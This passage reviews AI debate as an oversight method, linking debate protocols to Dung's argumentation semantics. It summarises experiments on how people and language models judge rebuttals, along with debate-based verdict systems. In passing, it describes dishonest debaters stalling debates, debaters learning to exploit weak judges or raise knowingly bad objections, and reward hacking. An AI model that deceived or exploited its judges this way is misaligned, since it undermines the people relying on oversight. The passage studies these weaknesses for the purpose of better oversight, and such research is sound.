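Dung's definitions take a complete list of successful attacks as given. The protocol of Li and colleagues likewise takes as given an agreed rule for combining sub-claims, and a person judges only the bottom-level claims. The rule can also be wrong. If most papers in a field share the same mistake, perfectly honest play leads to a false verdict, and the debaters have no way to attack the rule. Barnes and Christiano's rules gave them one. Each round included an extra question about which answer was better given everything said in that round, so a debater could accept the opponent's individual statements but dispute what followed from them.

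Dung's labelling can serve as the agreed rule. If Alice says that an argument with $q$ attackers is in, a mistake about any one attacker can overturn the answer, so the sensitivity is $q$. If she says that an argument is out because a certain attacker is in, the answer can't change unless she is wrong about that attacker, so the sensitivity is 1. Only the arguments that Alice defends add to the work of verification. If each line has five of these, with three attackers each, their sensitivities multiply to $3^5 = 243$, which is also the number of branches in a full strategy for the grounded game. Acceptance takes a lot of work to verify because Alice must answer every attack.

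The protocol has no cycles, because each round moves one level down a tree of fixed depth. All of Dung's semantics would agree on such a tree. Without a fixed depth, debaters can return to earlier questions. Barnes and Christiano found that when the rules chose at random which side would pick the next sub-claim, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time it got the choice, and the debate might never end. They made debaters give up a small part of their score to pick the next sub-claim, and ended the debate when neither was willing to.

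A debate of fixed depth also avoids giving an advantage to whoever speaks last, because it ends with a claim that a person checks directly. But $d$ splits must be enough to reach claims that people judge correctly. If they are, no further argument can change the verdict. An attack graph with missing arguments doesn't require this assumption about the judge.

Very little published work connects AI debate protocols with Dung's argumentation frameworks. The papers on doubly-efficient, prover-estimator, query-efficient and sensitivity-based debate don't cite Dung. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies AI debate as a game and describes argumentation frameworks as less relevant. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) models debates as Dung frameworks and automatically checks whether a proponent has a strategy that guarantees acceptance, but it isn't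 about AI oversight. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) comes closer, since it uses argumentation semantics to evaluate language models as judges. Systems such as ARGORA and Qnt-Arg compute verdicts from arguments that language models produce, but offer no guarantee against a debater trying to mislead the judge. There seems to be no published oversight protocol that uses Dung's semantics to reach its verdict, and no theorem that carries a guarantee from one field to the other.

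## How human and machine judges evaluate rebuttals

Dung's labelling assumes that an objection loses all its force once another argument defeats it. The guarantees for debate protocols assume that the judge gets certain claims right. Researchers have tested both assumptions by asking people and language models to assess claims before and after rebuttals.

### Answered objections keep some of their force

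In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) asked 20 people in Dubai to rate claims from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Each person saw a claim on its own, then with an objection, then with the objection and a reply to it. In one of the six examples, the claim is that Alex's car will stop because its battery isn't working. The objection is that the car got a new battery today, so the battery works. The reply is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

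The average rating was 5.9 for the claim alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply. The reply restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost to the objection, a little under two thirds, whereas all of Dung's semantics predict a full recovery.

But the replies didn't fully defeat the objections. Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people to rate the objections' conclusions, and the replies lowered the average only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. This isn't surprising, since Alex could have changed the battery at home. Dung's theory predicts that an argument recovers fully when its attacker is rejected, but makes no prediction when people still half believe the attacker. The partial recovery may just reflect weak replies.

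Theories that assign arguments numerical strengths can predict these ratings. If we convert the ratings to strengths between 0 and 1, quadratic energy predicts ratings of 4.3 after the objection and 4.9 after the reply, and DF-QuAD predicts 2.6 and 3.4. The actual ratings, 4.0 and 5.2, are closer to quadratic energy, though the reply raised the rating more than either rule predicts. The comparison is rough because believing a conclusion isn't the same as finding an argument strong.

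As a psychological explanation, Rahwan and colleagues suggested that people in an experiment go along with the arguments they see, but start to think of other objections once the experimenter raises one. In 2021, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea and a variant of it in three online experiments, reported in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. Each experiment had 130 participants, of whom 96 to 110 finished.

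- **Same procedure.** The average was 5.61 for the claim alone and 5.21 after the reply, so the effect is real but perhaps smaller than in Dubai.
- **All arguments at once.** If the sudden appearance of an objection were the problem, showing everything together should have raised the final rating. It was 5.12, not detectably different from 5.21.
- **General rules first.** These participants knew from the start what kinds of objection were possible. They gave higher ratings both before and after the rebuttals, but the gap between the two remained.

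Neither version of the explanation did well. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues couldn't rule out an order effect, because the claim always came first and people may be slow to give up or restore what they heard first.

Whatever the cause, an objection can lower a judge's confidence in an argument even after a correct reply. Rahwan and colleagues advise software agents that argue with people to avoid subjects that might bring up an objection, even one the agent could answer. An opponent has the opposite incentive, to raise as many objections as possible. If developers train debaters on such judgments, the debaters may learn to raise objections they know to be bad.

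### Do people see the same attacks?

The experimenters in Dubai meant each attack to go one way, with the reply attacking the objection and the objection attacking the claim. *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) tested whether 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation saw the attacks that way. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers did. Most saw the arguments as attacking each other. For example, the closed garage is a reason to doubt that the car got a new battery, but anyone who is sure about the new battery has a reason to doubt that the garage was closed.

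Dung's theory makes a different prediction if the objection and the reply attack each other. The grounded semantics then leaves the claim undecided, and under the preferred semantics it is only credulously accepted. A participant who rated the claim lower at the end would therefore be following the theory. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues regard this as a serious alternative to the view that people mark down any argument that has attackers. They also question how much such findings matter for a theory of how people should argue. People are notoriously bad at reasoning about probability, but few conclude that probability theory is wrong.

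The wording of the question matters too. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) showed 1,048 people in the UK and the US three arguments at once and asked them to rate the strength of each from 1 to 5. In one version, the claim was that it won't rain today, the objection was that there are clouds, and the reply was that clouds of this type don't produce rain. An answer counted as consistent with reinstatement if the claim scored higher than the objection and no higher than the reply. Depending on the group, only 10% to 17% of people gave such an answer. Among those who saw the rain example without a drawing of the argument graph, the claim averaged 2.3, the objection 3.2 and the reply 4.1.

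This result seems to contradict the Dubai result because the two studies asked different questions. In the Dubai study, people rated how likely the conclusion was. Here they rated the arguments, and the claim about rain came without any reason. Someone could accept the reply, be confident that it will stay dry and still call the unsupported claim a weak argument. The same ambiguity can affect an AI debate, where a judge might pick either the side that argued better or the answer more likely to be true.

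Petrović and colleagues also showed some participants a drawing of the attack graph, which made no detectable difference. An earlier study by Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic found that drawings help, but its participants first went through a tutorial. People in the Petrović study were less likely to rate the unanswered reply above the arguments under attack when the objection appealed to the idea that natural water is healthier than lab-produced water. A technical error left that study's four groups with between 116 and 400 people each, so it may have missed small effects.

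### Contradictory replies

In the threads example, the coder's two replies contradicted each other, but each defeated the objection. In such a case, the grounded semantics leaves the claim undecided, while the preferred semantics accepts it. Rahwan and colleagues ran a second experiment on this question with 47 people, about half of whom saw two contradictory replies instead of one. *Experiments for Assessing Floating Reinstatement in Argument-based Reasoning* (Rahwan, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2010) describes the same experiment and lists its four examples.

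The claim recovered about as much with two contradictory replies as with one, and whether a participant preferred one of the two replies made no detectable difference. Rahwan and colleagues take this as support for the preferred semantics. But with so few people in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

The published averages also combine examples that should be treated differently. In one, the objection is that Cody is a bird, and the replies are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. The replies contradict each other, but Cody can't fly in either case. In another, the objection is that a witness saw Stephen at the scene of a crime, and the replies are that he was at dinner with his family and that he was watching football in a stadium. These contradictory alibis should make a judge more suspicious, just as contradictory witnesses are a poor basis for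 a conviction.

Cramer and Guillaume's main study had 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. They answered alone, discussed the arguments in groups of three to five, then answered alone again, and only the final answers counted. When there was a single reply to the objection, most students accepted the claim and rejected the objection, as every semantics predicts. Sixty students saw two replies that contradicted each other. For examples about science, all their answers about the claim and the objection agreed with the preferred semantics and none with the grounded semantics. Agreement with the preferred semantics was 97.5% for examples about a calculation tool but only 67.5% for news reports, possibly because many students found it hard to believe the claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

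The science example is an unusually easy case, however. The claim is that a specimen consists of an enzyme, because it contains only amylase, which is an enzyme. The objection is that, according to a research article, amylase isn't an enzyme. Each of the two replies cites a study that corrects the article. A Harvard study found that amylase is a biologically active enzyme, and an Oxford study found that it is an inactive one. The replies conflict on whether amylase is active, but either one supports the claim, because both imply that amylase is an enzyme. People who accept the claim here might still reject one that depends on contradictory alibis.

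The other 25 students saw three replies that attacked one another in a ring and each attacked the objection. The grounded and preferred semantics leave both the claim and the objection undecided. CF2, stage and stage2 accept the claim and reject the objection. Of the students' answers about these two arguments, 56% agreed with CF2, 12% with the grounded and preferred semantics, and 32% with neither.

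Baumann and colleagues' weakly preferred semantics, which came two years later, does worse. It leaves out the ring because nobody can accept any of the ring's members, so it accepts the objection and rejects the claim, the opposite of what most students did. But this was one example with 25 people, and its claim relied on a 1962 encyclopedia that some students may have distrusted for its age, so it would be a mistake to choose a semantics for AI oversight on this basis.

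### People and models before and after a debate

These experiments used a few sentences at a time, whereas judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) read full debates between AI systems. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. This setup is called consultancy. In all, 507 people took part.

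Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This favours debate, but less clearly than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if debate had only confused people into guessing, and 57.6% isn't far above chance.

The results for language models were mixed. The table shows accuracy for people and for models that answered without instructions about what to believe.

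| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. This fits the earlier experiments they review, in which debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

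To study models that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or a false view of the general topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, so on average the debate moved it further towards its starting view. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false view rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the models to stay in character but also to change their view if given strong reasons, so they may have resisted correction partly because they were following instructions.

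A judge that never changes its mind is a problem for any definition of a settled verdict based on whether further arguments change the outcome. No argument can overturn this judge's verdict, but that is no evidence that the verdict is right.

The quality of model judges matters because developers use them to train debaters. Carro and colleagues cite two training results from 2026. Wells and co-authors found that reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and co-authors found that debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted) compared with standard training on feedback from an AI model. Debate training can therefore help even with an imperfect judge, though the first result shows that the judge's flaws remain.

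### Who speaks last, and when to stop

Findings on speaking order are mixed. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn simultaneously because their earlier work had found that alternating turns can favour the second speaker. In Liu and colleagues' study, which used detective stories, readers mostly sided with the first speaker when the debates contained no rhetorical tricks. The difference could come from the judges, the topics or the rules on new evidence, but neither study separates these possible causes.

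Every debate in Carro and colleagues' study had three turns per side, so the results don't show how long a debate should last or how many verdicts a fourth turn would have reversed.

They collected evidence about one possible stopping rule, ending the debate when the judge feels sure. Among people who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose the right statement, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Confidence is therefore informative, but only 28% of judgments reached that level, and a quarter of those were wrong. This supports Irving and colleagues' decision to leave the judge's confidence out of their stopping rule.

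### Getting the graph from a transcript

If judges are unreliable, a language model could instead identify the attacks and a program could compute the verdict, though identifying the attacks is harder than computing the verdict.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tested four models from 2024 on 19 debates from an online collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and on the jury's discussions in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models had to rank a numbered list of arguments by strength without being told which arguments attacked or supported each other. The researchers compared each ranking with one that QuAD, a forerunner of DF-QuAD, computed from the true graph of attacks and supports.

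On the online debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples. The models did worse on longer debates. With worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for an act of the play with 11 arguments and 0.33 for one with 39. The order of the arguments also affected the results, although QuAD scores don't depend on it. When the researchers rearranged the arguments without changing any attack or support, the correlation for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

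A low correlation may not reflect bad judgment, because the computed ranking gave every argument the same base strength, and a model that marked down an argument for being silly would have scored lower for it. Recovering the graph is a fairer test. With the best prompt, the models found 63% of the attacks and supports in *Twelve Angry Men*, but 44% of the relations they reported were wrong. They did better on the shorter online debates. Current models are far more capable than these four and would probably make fewer mistakes, though even a few can matter.

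The patch debate shows how much. D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A, so A ("the patch is safe") is out. If the model misses B's attack on A, then A has no attacker and is in. If it misses D's attack on C, then C defeats B and A is again in. Missing only C's attack on B is harmless, because B still defeats A. Suppose the model finds each attack independently with probability $r$ and never invents one. A is wrongly in if the model misses B's attack on A, or finds that attack and C's attack on B but misses D's attack on C. The chance of a correct verdict is therefore

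$$1 - (1-r) - r^2(1-r) = r - r^2 + r^3.$$

For $r = 0.63$ this is 48%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. For $r = 0.95$ it is 90%.

An invented attack can do the same damage. If the model wrongly records that a remark that nothing attacks refutes D, then C defeats B and the patch passes.

Language models can also learn to compute the labels. In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to find grounded and complete extensions, using 60,000 randomly generated graphs with 6 to 25 arguments. The models did better on new graphs when the training examples explained each step of the labelling than when they gave only the answer. Models that were only told to reason step by step, without this training, did poorly. But an ordinary program solves graphs of this size exactly and almost instantly,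 so it makes more sense to use the language model to read the transcript, which the program can't do.

### Systems that compute the verdict

Han and colleagues compared several such systems on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates. The questions were about how people had decided, such as whether a reply changed a forum user's mind, which side gained more support from an audience, or whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. A system got credit for correctly predicting the decision, even if people had been persuaded by a dishonest argument, so the scores don't measure how well a system finds the truth.

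In Qnt-Arg, a system for debates, a language model plays each original speaker and writes one argument for or against the predicted outcome. In an optional second layer, each speaker adds one argument supporting and one attacking something in the first layer. A model scores the arguments and the links between them, and a version of DF-QuAD computes the final strength. An older system, ArgLLM, asks a model to produce supporting and attacking arguments for each claim, regardless of who took part in the debate.

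| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 74.38% |
| Majority of five answers from the same model | 76.44% |
| Model that outputs only probabilities | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, one layer | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one layer | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41% |

The second layer of Qnt-Arg adds 0.09 percentage points, or about two questions out of 2,186. It helped on three collections, hurt on two and made no difference on one. This is the closest the study comes to testing extra rounds, and on average the second layer barely helped.

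ArgLLM did much worse than asking the model directly. It starts each claim at a neutral strength of 0.5 and gives each argument a single score that also covers its link to the claim. When Han and colleagues put both features into two-layer Qnt-Arg, its accuracy fell to 72.37%, still almost eight points above ArgLLM. So most of the difference between the systems seems to be due to where the arguments come from. A likely reason is that a model asked to attack every claim will do so even when there is no good objection.

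The computation itself seems to help, since a language model that received the same arguments, links and scores was less accurate, at 75.07%, when it decided for itself. But the system starts from the estimate of the model that outputs only probabilities, and the arguments improve accuracy over that estimate by just 1.42 points, or about 31 questions. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 instead, accuracy is 74.75%, hardly better than a direct answer. When the initial estimate is at least 80% confident either way, the arguments correct 25 errors and introduce 33.

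One of Han and colleagues' cases is a debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, where the task was to predict whether the side in favour gained more audience support. It did, but the initial estimate was only 0.385. The arguments raised this to 0.526, just above the threshold of 0.5. Two of the arguments rebutted the other side's emotional stories on the grounds that such stories prove little about causes and mostly reinforce existing opposition. Without the links from these two rebuttals, the final strength is 0.492 and the prediction is wrong.

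Han and colleagues also built a fact-checking system, Qlt-Arg, which uses Dung's original theory. It treats each piece of retrieved evidence as an argument. If two pieces contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, and if their scores are equal, neither attacks. Because every attack goes from a higher score to a lower one, the graph has no cycles, and all of Dung's semantics accept the same arguments. A language model then receives all the evidence, the scores and the list of accepted arguments before it answers.

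In one example, a model must decide whether a very hot pepper burned a hole in a man's throat. A report's headline says that it did, but its text says that violent vomiting tore the hole. The text scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline and the model correctly answered no. If the scores had been reversed, the procedure would have rejected the text.

On a dataset of questions with conflicting sources, Qlt-Arg was right 80.33% of the time with ten pieces of evidence, compared with 78.23% for a model that saw only the evidence. The list of accepted evidence didn't help on its own. Accuracy fell to 76.72% with the list but no credibility scores, and was 78.52% with the scores but no list. In 73% of cases, the list contained all the evidence and so added no information. That share was higher in the other two datasets.

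### Voting and agreement

Taking the majority of five answers from one model involves no debate, yet it gives about half of Qnt-Arg's gain over a single answer. On the Supreme Court cases, it beats Qnt-Arg, 83.6% to 81.0%. When a group of debating models is compared with a single answer, a gain attributed to the debate may therefore come from having several answers. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote among the same number of answers.

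Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion among people who had read a debate. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Discussion could make panels of identical models less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true view and some with a false one, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panel's accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most judges began with the true view, accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%.

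There was no sign that correct answers were easier to defend. When consensus wasn't required, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 17.7% of the time, a difference that might be due to chance. Discussion did help mixed panels of seven judges, each randomly assigned one of five models, and their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

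Many multi-agent systems nevertheless stop when the participants agree, even though an argument's acceptability depends on whether anyone has answered the objections to it. Suppose three models discuss the patch, and the one that raised D ("the lock is released early on errors") gives in because the other two think the patch is safe. All three now agree, but D still has no attacker, so A is still out. Likewise, if D is correct and the coder has no answer to it, the coder can keep insisting that the patch is safe without weakening D.

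A system that stops when its models agree could guard against this by listing the objections and checking that each one has a reply or no longer affects the verdict. A model that changes its answer would have to identify the argument that led to the change. If it can't, the change adds a vote but no argument, so the labels should stay the same.
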